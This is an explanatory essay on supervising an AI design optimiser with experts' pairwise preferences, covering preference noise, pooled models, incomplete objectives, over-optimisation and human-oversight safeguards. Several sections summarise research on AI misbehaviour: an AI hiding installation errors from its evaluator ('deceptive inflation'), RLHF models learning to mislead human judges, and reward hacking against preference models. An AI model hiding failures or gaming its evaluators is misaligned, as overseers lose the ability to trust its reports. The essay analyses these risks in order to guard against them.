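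Wu and Gardner ran simulations on six test functions with two to seven design parameters. After a few starting pairs, each method selected 100 comparisons. The noise was set so that comparisons among the best 1% of options were wrong 10% of the time in one series of tests and 30% in the other. The knowledge gradient beat the other methods on five of the six functions with the lower noise, and on nearly all of them with the higher noise. One of the other methods, designed for ordinary measurements rather than comparisons, also did well.

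An expert with an error rate of 10% would repeat 82% of her answers when asked again, and one with an error rate of 30% would repeat 58%. The medicinal chemists repeated about 80%, and the participants in the kidney study about 64% on some of the hardest pairs, so the simulated noise is not unrealistically low. But the 30% applies only to choices among the very best options, and the overall error rate is lower because errors are rarer when the options are further apart.

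In a case study without noise, EUBO came slightly closer to the best option than the knowledge gradient did, missing it by 0.0182 instead of 0.0191. Wu and Gardner attribute this to the knowledge gradient assuming more noise than there was, which made its choices too cautious. EUBO chose pairs very close to its best guess, while the knowledge gradient spread them out around it. With a human expert, spreading the pairs out may be better, because nearly identical designs are the hardest for her to tell apart.

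Earlier methods could require a lot of work from an expert. In Li and colleagues' 2022 method, the expert compares every pair among ten candidates, which takes 45 questions, and does this again every ten generations of the search. They tested it on 48 problems with up to ten objectives, using a simulated decision-maker that followed a fixed formula. A human engineer would probably tire, and she might change her mind between consultations.

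### Why independent noise is too easy a test

Two engineers who are wrong equally often can teach the AI very different objectives. Suppose emissions should decide 20% of the pairs. The first engineer considers every attribute but gets a random 20% of her answers wrong. The second ignores emissions but makes no other errors, so she is also wrong 20% of the time. After enough answers, the AI learns roughly the right exchange rates from the first engineer, but it learns from the second that emissions are worth nothing.

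The second engineer also looks more reliable than the first. Her answers fit a weighted sum of yield and cost perfectly, so the program estimates that she makes almost no errors. A developer who judged each engineer's model by how well it predicts her answers would prefer the second engineer's. The AI would then choose designs with high yield and low cost, however much they polluted.

Drift causes a different problem if the program's model assumes that utilities stay fixed. Suppose an engineer picks A over B 80% of the time at the start of a session and 20% at the end, and the program gets 50 answers from each period. It estimates that the two designs are equally good, with a margin of error of about 0.4 units of utility. But she preferred A by 1.39 units at first and B by 1.39 units later, so her preference was well outside that margin in both periods.

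The order of the questions matters too. People's first few answers can be the noisiest, and an adaptive program uses them to decide where to search. If those answers lead it to the wrong kind of design, most of the later questions will be about small differences between designs the engineer doesn't want. Independent noise can also mislead the program early on, but a simulation that gives every answer the same amount of noise will underestimate how often this happens.

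Developers could make the simulations harder by including experts who count the attributes on which a design wins, ignore differences below a threshold or stop considering emissions after 40 questions. The developers would still know the simulated experts' true priorities, so they could measure how far the AI's final choice was from the best one. They could also test whether repeated pairs expose the problem before the AI acts on the model.

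### What one model does with experts who disagree

If several experts answer the questions, a program can treat all their answers as if they came from one person, as the researchers did with the medicinal chemists. Suppose 60% of the answers come from engineers who care only about cost and 40% from engineers who care only about safety. They compare three designs:

- Design A is the cheapest and the least safe.
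- Design B is the safest and costs a little more.
- Design C is less safe than B and costs more.

A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, and everybody prefers B to C. For every 100 comparisons of each pair, B wins 140 times, A wins 120 and C wins 40. The fitted Bradley–Terry utilities put B 0.31 above A, so the model predicts that 58% of answers will favour B over A, but only 40% do.

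This happens because the best-fitting utilities predict the right total number of wins for each design, even if they can't match every pair. Designs with more wins therefore get higher utilities. The *Borda count*, a voting rule, also ranks options by their total wins. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) showed that Bradley–Terry fitting follows the Borda count whenever preferences depend on something the model leaves out, such as who is answering or which criterion that person has in mind.

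B may be a fair compromise, since neither group ranks it last. But nobody decided that the AI should compromise in this way, and the result depends on which designs the program happened to show. Without C, which nobody would choose, A would lead by 0.41 and the AI would recommend it instead of B. A program that selects pairs adaptively could change the result further by asking about some pairs more often than others.

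In this example, the pooled model goes against the majority, but it can also leave out a minority. Drago and colleagues cite a study by Chakraborty and colleagues in which a single utility function reflects the majority's preferences and leaves out other people's. They also cite Ge and colleagues, who show that a Bradley–Terry model can even contradict a preference that everyone shares.

One person can cause the same problem. An engineer who puts cost first on 60% of days and safety first on the others would give the same answers as the two groups, so the program could not distinguish the two cases from the answers alone.

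### Separate models and latent groups

The developer can avoid pooling by fitting a separate model for each expert. This keeps their disagreements visible but requires a full set of answers from each expert. If five engineers each have to answer 75 questions, the developer needs 375 answers in total. The developer then has to combine the five models or ask the engineers to agree on a design.

Averaging the fitted utilities gives more influence to people who choose consistently. Suppose one engineer picks A over B 95% of the time and another picks B over A 73% of the time. Their fitted utility gaps are 2.9 and 1 in opposite directions, so the average favours A. But fitted utilities measure preferences relative to noise, so the first engineer may have a larger gap because she makes fewer mistakes, not because she cares more about the choice. Rescaling each engineer's utilities to run from 0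 to 1 removes this effect, but it assumes that the gap between the best and worst designs matters equally to all of them.

Dubey and colleagues let the program look for *latent groups* of preferences. Each group has its own weights, and the program estimates these weights and how often each group's priorities determine an answer. Some of its questions help identify which group is active, and others refine the weights within a group.

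In one of the simulated comparisons, this method's final choice fell short of the best possible one by 0.282 units of utility, compared with 0.697 for a method that assumed a single utility function. Part of this advantage comes from the simulation's design, because the simulated answers came from groups like those the method is designed to find. When all the answers came from one set of priorities, a method designed for a single utility function did better.

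For the plastics plant, Dubey and colleagues simulated answers, 40% of which were governed by economic priorities, 35% by environmental ones and 25% by health. The program estimated these shares well but slightly underestimated the smallest, which is a concern if the smallest group is the safety specialists. When the developer knows who gave each answer, using that information is better than having the program infer it.

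Once the groups are found, someone also has to decide how to combine their preferences. Dubey and colleagues' program recommends the design with the highest average utility, weighting each group by its estimated share. That may suit one engineer whose priorities vary, if the plant has to serve all the situations she has in mind. But with a panel of experts, hiring two more cost engineers would change the objective.

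### One comparison per attribute

A developer can also ask a separate question about each attribute. Drago and colleagues mention chatbot research in which people say which of two responses is more helpful and, separately, which is less harmful. The program fits one model to each set of answers. An expert might find these questions easier than an overall judgement because she doesn't have to weigh the attributes against each other.

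Asking about each attribute separately is most useful for attributes that nobody can measure directly, such as the clarity of a memo or the texture of a meat substitute. Asking the engineer which plant has the higher yield adds little, because the simulator already gives the figures. Separate questions also cannot show how much yield she would give up for lower emissions, so someone still has to supply the weights.

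Drago and colleagues also describe a method in which the expert sees the weights together with the options. For example, she might judge which of two ways of driving is better if safety counts for 70% and speed for 30%. If she does this for many different weightings, the program can learn good solutions for each of them. But Drago and colleagues think this method puts an extra burden on the expert, who has to estimate how good each option is on every attribute and then do the weighting in her head. Developers also still have to find out what their own priorities are.

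### Vector-valued rewards and who sets the trade-off

Drago and colleagues propose a method that keeps several utilities without asking the expert about each one. The expert compares two courses of action, such as two ways of driving a car, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that she cannot compare them. The program fits a *vector-valued reward*, a list with one utility for each objective. The developer has to say how many objectives there are, but not how to measure them.

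Let δ be the list of differences between the two options' utilities, one for each of m objectives. Each answer gets a score:

- the first is better: half the sum of δ
- the second is better: minus half the sum of δ
- equally good: a constant α
- cannot compare: γ√m × (standard deviation of δ) + β

The probability of an answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of these exponentials for all four answers. The constants α, β and γ describe how readily the expert gives the last two answers. Suppose there are two objectives, with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.6. If one option is better than the other by 4 on the first objective and worse by 4 on the second, the expert says she cannot compare the two options 89% of the time. If it is better by 4 on both, she prefers it 95% of the time.

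This approach uses answers that most programs throw away. Allowing these answers may also improve the others. Drago and colleagues cite an experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022), in which people who could postpone a choice were more consistent than people who had to choose. But an expert may also be unable to compare two options because she lacks information or finds the question unclear. The model does not cover this case, so it would treat her confusion as a conflict between objectives.

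The answers also don't fully reveal the separate objectives, because they depend only on the sum and standard deviation of the differences. With three objectives, an option that is better by (3, 0, 0) and one that is better by (2, 2, −1) have the same sum and standard deviation, so the expert gives each answer with the same probability. But the first option is at least as good on every objective, and the second involves a trade-off. Drago and colleagues prove that, with three or more objectives, infinitely many reward vectors fit the same answers equally well. With two, the answers identify the objectives except for their labels and the strength of the conflict between them.

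The method can still recover the sum of the utilities in every case. An AI given only this sum as its objective will choose correctly under the model's assumptions. The AI can also look for other Pareto-optimal solutions, but the guarantees weaken with three objectives and disappear with more. These mathematical results are illustrated with a small simulated grid but have not been tested with human experts. The plastics plant has seven attributes, well beyond the number of objectives the method can separate.

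Drago and colleagues do not ask the expert for weights, so somebody else may end up setting the trade-off. If the AI maximises the plain sum, it follows the trade-off implied by the expert's clear preferences, because the sum is the utility that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model would fit to those answers alone. It would also choose between options she said she could not compare. If the AI instead produces a set of Pareto-optimal solutions, whoever picks one or chooses the weights sets the trade-off.

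The engineer's problem is almost the reverse of the one Drago and colleagues study. She already has figures for yield, cost and emissions but lacks a way to weigh them against each other. A vector-valued reward would only give her those same figures again. Her "cannot compare" answers would still be useful, because they show where the AI should stop and offer her a short list of designs.

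## Whether pairwise judgements can supervise an AI whose objective is incomplete

Even if nobody can write down the whole objective, an engineer's comparisons may be enough to supervise an AI that searches for plant designs. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The engineer can tell which of two outcomes is better.
2. The pairs she judges cover the kinds of choice the AI will face.
3. She sees every consequence that matters.
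4. The preference model stays accurate for the outcomes that the AI reaches by optimising it.

If all four are true, the AI will choose roughly as she would. But each can fail on its own. An engineer with excellent judgement will choose wrongly if she can't see that one of the designs leaks, and a model that fits all her answers may still be wrong about a design unlike any she has judged.

### Judging work beyond one's own ability

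Experts make errors even on work they understand, as the chemists and attorneys did. The problem is more serious if the AI's work is too difficult for the expert to assess at all. Lambert would reply that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, but the evidence for this is mixed.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people recruited online fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The people were right 75.1% of the time on average, and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the people's majority answer was right 71.3% of the time and the AI's 60.5%. Using people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. People can therefore correct an AI that is more accurate than they are overall, provided that someone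 knows when to ask them.

Training an AI on people's preferences can also make its mistakes harder to spot, weakening the judgement that the training relies on. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a language model's output was correct. RLHF made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% for questions about a text and by 18.3% for programming. An engineer choosing a plant has far more than ten minutes, so these figures probably exaggerate her difficulty.

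These tasks all have correct answers, but choosing between two plants also involves a trade-off that no measurement can settle. The engineer's judgement is therefore most useful when simulations or tests supply the facts and she only has to weigh them.

In a legal memo, the facts and the trade-off are harder to separate, because only someone who knows the law can tell whether the memo has left out an important exception. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that non-specialists can't reliably judge specialist work such as health advice or the analysis of a geopolitical crisis. It also found that a leading AI model agreed far less with the expert consensus without calibration to the experts' reasoning, and that rewriting the instructions did not close the gap. An AI judge therefore can't easily replace the expert.

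### Choices that the pairs did not cover

The engineer's 75 pairs will include common kinds of design but may miss rare ones. If a kind makes up 2% of ordinary designs, about three of 75 random pairs will contain one. If it makes up 0.1%, there is an 86% chance that none will. Missing a rare kind hardly matters if the AI chooses designs at random, because it will rarely choose one of that kind. But an optimising AI will pick the rare design every time if the model overrates it.

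*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible outputs. Two are common, making up 49% of outputs each, and have an acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third makes up 2% and has an acceptability of 0.4. The AI's objective gives a weight of 0.6 to acceptability and 0.4 to a spurious feature. Suppose the spurious feature is 1 for the rare output and 0 for the others:

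| Output | Share | Acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score correlates well with acceptability among ordinary outputs (0.82). But the rare output has the highest score, so an AI that maximises the score always chooses it, and average acceptability falls from 0.74 to 0.40.

The argument can reasonably be defended for attributes that always matter in the same way, because a preference model learns from attributes and doesn't need to see every kind of design. If the engineer prefers lower energy costs in all her comparisons, she will probably prefer them in a new kind of plant too. This defence fails where her preferences change abruptly, for example at a legal limit on emissions that none of her pairs came near.

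### An attribute missing from the model

Covering more designs does not help if the model lacks an attribute. Suppose a company has nine million euros to divide among yield, energy saving and leak prevention. The true value of a plan is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts in millions, so each extra million spent on one goal adds less than the one before. The best plan is an even split, which is worth 3 × √3 ≈ 5.20.

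The table that the engineer sees has no column for leaks, and neither does the preference model. She assumes that leak prevention is the same in both designs and chooses correctly between the figures she has. The model learns her preferences for yield and energy saving perfectly, so its score is the sum of two square roots. The AI then moves money out of leak prevention:

| Yield, energy saving, leak prevention | Model's score | True value |
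|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7 | 2.00 | 4.65 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

If the AI starts from the even split, it raises the score from 3.46 to 4.24 while the true value falls from 5.20 to 4.24. If it starts from a plan that spends too much on leak prevention, the first changes raise the true value and later ones lower it, so someone who checked only the early results would conclude that the objective was working.

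The AI does most of the damage at the end. Between the even split and the plan that still spends one million on leak prevention, it makes 69% of its total gain in score but does only 21% of the damage. Stopping early would avoid most of the damage, but nobody can tell from the score alone where to stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) that this is a general pattern. In their model, an AI optimises an objective that includes only some of the attributes a person cares about. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the AI could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

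The theorem assumes that:

- the person always wants more of every attribute
- the AI's objective always rewards more of every attribute it includes
- raising any attribute uses up a shared and limited resource, and lowering it frees some
- every attribute has a lowest possible level
- the AI optimises its objective completely and nobody changes the objective

A second theorem shows that the person's utility ends up below any given level if the omitted attribute can fall low enough. The theorem also assumes, roughly, that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. In the budget example, spending can't fall below zero, so the loss is limited to 0.95.

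Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but its objective includes only two of these. Whichever two they choose, total utility eventually falls below its starting level.

The assumption about shared resources is the easiest to question. Leaks waste product, so a plant that leaks badly may also have a poor yield, and an AI that maximises yield would then prevent leaks even if nobody mentioned them. The theorem doesn't cover such cases. But the AI would prevent leaks only as long as they reduced yield, and it might find a design that leaks a cheap solvent instead of product.

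### An expert who sees only part of an outcome

In the budget example, the engineer doesn't know about leaks, but the AI doesn't try to influence what she sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when an AI can influence what its evaluator sees. In one of its examples, an AI installs software and a person judges its work from a log. The AI can run the installation so that error messages don't appear in the log. If the log contains no message, the person can't tell whether the installation failed silently or the AI never attempted it.

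Suppose that the installation works half the time, and that a person who sees an empty log considers both explanations equally likely. With some invented values, the results are:

| What happened | True value | Value as the person sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeds | 6 | 6 |
| Installation fails with an error message | −5 | −5 |
| Installation fails silently | −6 | −3 |
| No attempt | 0 | −3 |

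An ordinary attempt is worth 0.5 on average. An attempt with hidden errors is worth 0 but appears to be worth 1.5, so the AI learns to hide errors. In this example, the AI would stop hiding them only if the person thought that at least five in six empty logs concealed a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the AI gets a higher score by making people overestimate its work. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which the AI gives up real value to prove that it has done well. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. They prove that if the AI's behaviour is the best judged by what the person sees, but not truly the best, it must show at least one of these faults compared with the truly best behaviour. The proof assumes that the same events always look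 the same to the person, and that her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to what she believes happened.

More comparisons don't solve this, because in the software example a successful installation looks the same to the person whether or not the AI suppressed error messages. Her answers reveal only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely she considers each. Many utility functions fit her answers equally well, and some reward hiding errors.

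The researchers also tried telling the program what the person can see and what she believes when something is hidden. This led to the best behaviour in three of four tests with simulated people, while the standard method failed in all four. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck. Their method also requires the developer to know the person's beliefs, which will rarely be possible when an engineer is judging a complicated plant.

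### Over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* means raising a preference model's score past the point where the true value starts to fall. It can happen even if the model includes every attribute, because a model fitted to limited data overrates some outcomes and underrates others. The AI looks for the highest score, so it tends to find the overrated outcomes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this in language models. The researchers used a large "gold" model in place of human judges, trained smaller preference models on its comparisons, and then optimised an AI against these smaller models. The true value, as scored by the gold model, first rose roughly with the square root of the *KL divergence* and then fell. KL divergence measures how far the AI's outputs had moved from those it produced at the start. A common precaution is to penalise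 the AI for moving too far, but in these tests the penalty did not measurably improve the true score that the AI reached at a given distance.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the same rise and fall occurs across training methods and model sizes. The survey calls it a "structural guarantee" when an AI optimises a compressed objective. This claim is too strong, since even Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result depends on several assumptions.

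Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their theory, the gain in true value can't exceed

σ √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the spread of true values among the possible outcomes, K is the limit on the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of outcomes relevant to the task. If every outcome is relevant, 75 comparisons cap the gain at 3.2σ and 750 comparisons cap it at 3.8σ, so ten times as many answers raise the cap by only about a fifth. The theory suggests letting K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A tighter limit wastes some of what the data could support, and a looser one risks over-optimisation.

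The theory assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so comparing two designs reveals nothing about similar ones. The engineer's preference model does learn from similarities, so these caps may not apply to her. But language models also learn from similarities, and the theory described them well. The researchers varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true score the AI reached with each number. These peaks closely followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, even when random errors reversed a third of the answers.

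As in the 2022 study, a large model supplied the answers instead of people. The researchers also needed the true scores, which a developer doesn't have, to find each peak. The result is a warning that more data brings slowly diminishing returns, but a developer can't use it to determine exactly when to stop.

Choung and colleagues used their model of chemists' preferences to guide a program that designs new molecules. They found it useful to constrain or stop the optimisation when scores neared the limits of those in their data, about -9 and +9. Otherwise, the program produced odd molecules, including some that were chemically invalid. They attribute this to the program exploiting the model in regions its training data did not cover. They noticed the problem in practice rather than testing for it in an experiment, and they do not report how often it happened. Invalid molecules are easy to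 detect, but a valid, useless molecule with an inflated score would be harder to notice.

These examples show why a good fit to the expert's answers is not enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point in statistical terms, noting that a developer first estimates the objective from data and then optimises it, which moves the AI towards outcomes that the data may not represent. Testing the model on randomly chosen pairs measures its accuracy on ordinary designs, so a better test is to have the engineer compare the AI's highest-scoring designs with some that scored slightly lower.

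### Better is not the same as acceptable

Even a perfect preference model can't show whether the design it ranks highest is good enough to build. If the engineer prefers A to B, both may be excellent or both may be dangerous. More comparisons won't show which, because fitted utilities have no natural zero.

The zero on a fitted model's scale may look meaningful when it isn't. Choung and colleagues added a small penalty on large scores, which keeps the scores centred on zero. A molecule that scores zero is therefore near the middle of the scale, but it may or may not be worth making, because the chemists' answers look the same whether they are comparing two molecules with serious faults or two good ones.

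An AI that has to recommend the best available design will recommend one even if all of them are unacceptable. One remedy is to include a reference option whose value the engineer understands, such as keeping the existing plant. If she prefers the existing plant to every new design, the AI should recommend building nothing. She then only has to judge whether a design is better than the existing plant, not whether it is acceptable in itself, but this works only if she finds the existing plant acceptable. If that plant is unsafe, a design she prefers to it could still be unsafe.

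The alternative is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each design, but the answer can depend on which other designs the expert has just seen, as it may have for the oncologists. For safety, a limit that engineers agree on before seeing any designs is probably more reliable than a judgement made during a comparison.

### What each safeguard can repair

Several safeguards can make the argument stronger, but they support different premises.

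| Safeguard | What it can repair |
|---|---|
| New questions as the AI reaches new outcomes | gaps in the pairs, and errors that optimisation brings out |
| Caution where the model is uncertain | errors that optimisation brings out |
| Fixed constraints outside the model | known risks that the model leaves out, and unacceptable outcomes |
| Checklists and AI critiques | limits of the expert's judgement, and consequences she overlooks |
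| Human approval of the final choice | errors in the model, and unacceptable outcomes |

The developer can pause the search from time to time, ask the engineer new questions about the designs the AI has reached, and refit the model. Lin and colleagues do this between batches of experiments, but they tested it only with simulated experts.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of questions and training on a small language model, using another model in place of human judges. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, though for most methods the gains diminished after the third round and a small amount remained after the fourth. Fitting the preference model to the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the other ways of combining them. Restarting the AI from its original state each round was robust, but an AI that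 continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. For the engineer, this suggests keeping her old answers, unless her preferences have changed, and restarting the search after each set of questions.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates can also, in theory, solve the problem of an incomplete objective. Suppose the company starts with 1 million euros for yield, 2 million for energy saving and 6 million for leak prevention. In each round, the engineer gives the AI only the two attributes where an extra euro would add the most and the least value, and the AI has to leave the third unchanged.

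| Round | Plan | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 6 | 4.86 |
| 1: yield and leak prevention | 3.5, 2, 3.5 | 5.16 |
| 2: energy saving and leak prevention | 3.5, 2.75, 2.75 | 5.19 |

Further rounds approach the even split, although the AI never has the complete objective. But the engineer has to know the current level of every attribute and how much she cares about it. So the method helps when she knows about leaks but can't put everything into one formula, not when nobody has thought of leaks. The AI must also change things slowly enough for her to respond, which is easy to arrange for plant designs because nothing happens until the company builds one.

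A program can act cautiously by subtracting a penalty from the score of any design whose utility is uncertain. Suppose one design has an expected utility of 5 with a standard deviation of 3, and another has 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting one standard deviation from each gives scores of 2 and 3.5, so the program picks the second. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, measure uncertainty by fitting several preference models and seeing where they disagree. Wolf and colleagues report that averaging such models brought limited improvement, so they also tested using the lowest score.

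Caution doesn't help when every model omits the same attribute. If none of the models includes leak prevention, they will all give the highest score to the plan that spends nothing on it. Because their scores agree, the program will have high confidence in that plan and apply no penalty.

For such cases, the only caution that helps is to limit optimisation in general. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) discusses earlier proposals for doing this. In its model, as Aouad and colleagues summarise it, an AI that optimises over a large set of outcomes will very probably do catastrophically badly. Limiting optimisation also prevents some real improvements, so it suits decisions where a bad outcome is much worse than a missed opportunity.

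**Fixed constraints.** A rule that applies regardless of the model's score can protect an attribute that the model leaves out. If the company requires at least two million for leak prevention, the AI will choose 3.5, 3.5 and 2, which is worth 5.16, only 0.04 less than the best plan. The company only needs to set a sensible minimum, which it can do without knowing how much leak prevention is worth compared with yield.

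A filter can only catch problems that someone has thought to write a rule for. Some molecules passed Choung and colleagues' filter for known problem structures but got bad scores from the model, and the team also found them unattractive, for reasons such as general complexity. The team thought rules for all such cases would be hard to write and would probably miss some. This evidence is qualitative and comes from the team's own inspection, but it suggests using rules for dangers that experts can name and pairwise comparisons for qualities they can't.

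An expert may judge better if a checklist or an AI critique shows her what to look for. In the attorneys' study, rubrics did worse than comparisons, but they were used in place of comparisons. A checklist that the engineer goes through before comparing two designs may work better, but the study did not test this.

Jain and colleagues tested several kinds of AI help on the sentences that their fact-checker was unsure about. When people saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only its search results and quotations, they did better, and the overall accuracy of people and AI together rose to 91.3%. But as people gained practice, the search results and quotations stopped making a difference, and the kinds of help that steered people more towards an answer became harmful. An AI assistant for the engineer should therefore show her the test results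 for a valve and leave the verdict to her.

*EduPanel* (2026) had 12 experts rate teaching videos before and after seeing an AI's scores and explanations. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73, and they agreed with one another more. No group rated the videos twice without help, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look. The improvement was also smaller when measured against a reference that involved no AI. The paper treats the higher agreement as independent evidence that the tool helps, but experts would also agree more if they all moved towards the same wrong score.

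In a *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate in five experiments with 507 participants, using scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people. About half started with a false belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI that argued for one answer and took questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

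The debate helped people correct themselves, but it didn't make them reliable. The percentages suggest a group of 92 people, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points, so 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. Accuracy on related questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish the paper's claim that the benefit carries over. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence or otherwise, may be more promising, since weighted voting reached 65.3%.

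A full debate may not be necessary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used AI judges on programming and logic tasks and found that one independent critique provided most of the benefit. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. Similarly, an AI critic's warning that a reactor will run above its pressure limit is useful to the engineer if she can look up both the expected pressure and the limit.

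None of these experiments involved a trade-off between conflicting attributes. They support using AI to find facts and overlooked consequences, but not to tell an expert how much yield is worth. If an AI critic also argued for a particular trade-off, the preference model might learn the critic's priorities instead of the expert's.

If the expert makes the final choice, as in Lin and colleagues' procedure, an error in the model won't necessarily determine the outcome. She can also notice something the model leaves out, as the oncologists did when they objected to a needle near the bowel.

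Approval works less well if she can't see the problem, or if every design on offer has the same fault. The AI searched for designs with high scores, so the ones she sees are those most likely to look good on the attributes in the table. The shortlist should therefore include some designs that the AI did not optimise, and she should be able to reject every design on it.

The number of decisions also limits how carefully people can judge each one. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), workshop participants had to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing the results, but they soon found this unachievable and decided to check a subset, focusing on tests where they expected the AI to make mistakes. Engineers can spend weeks on the final choice for a plant because their company builds only one, but nobody can spend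 that long on each answer a chatbot gives.

Measuring the benefit of approval is also difficult. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) studied a system in which an AI does social science research and a human investigator decides whether to approve it for publication. Three experts assessed 280 runs. Rejecting a study because of a design flaw counted as a success, since the purpose was to prevent unreliable claims. But an investigator who found a flaw in every study would then have a perfect record. A fair test of the engineer's approval would have to count the good designs she rejects as well as the bad ones.
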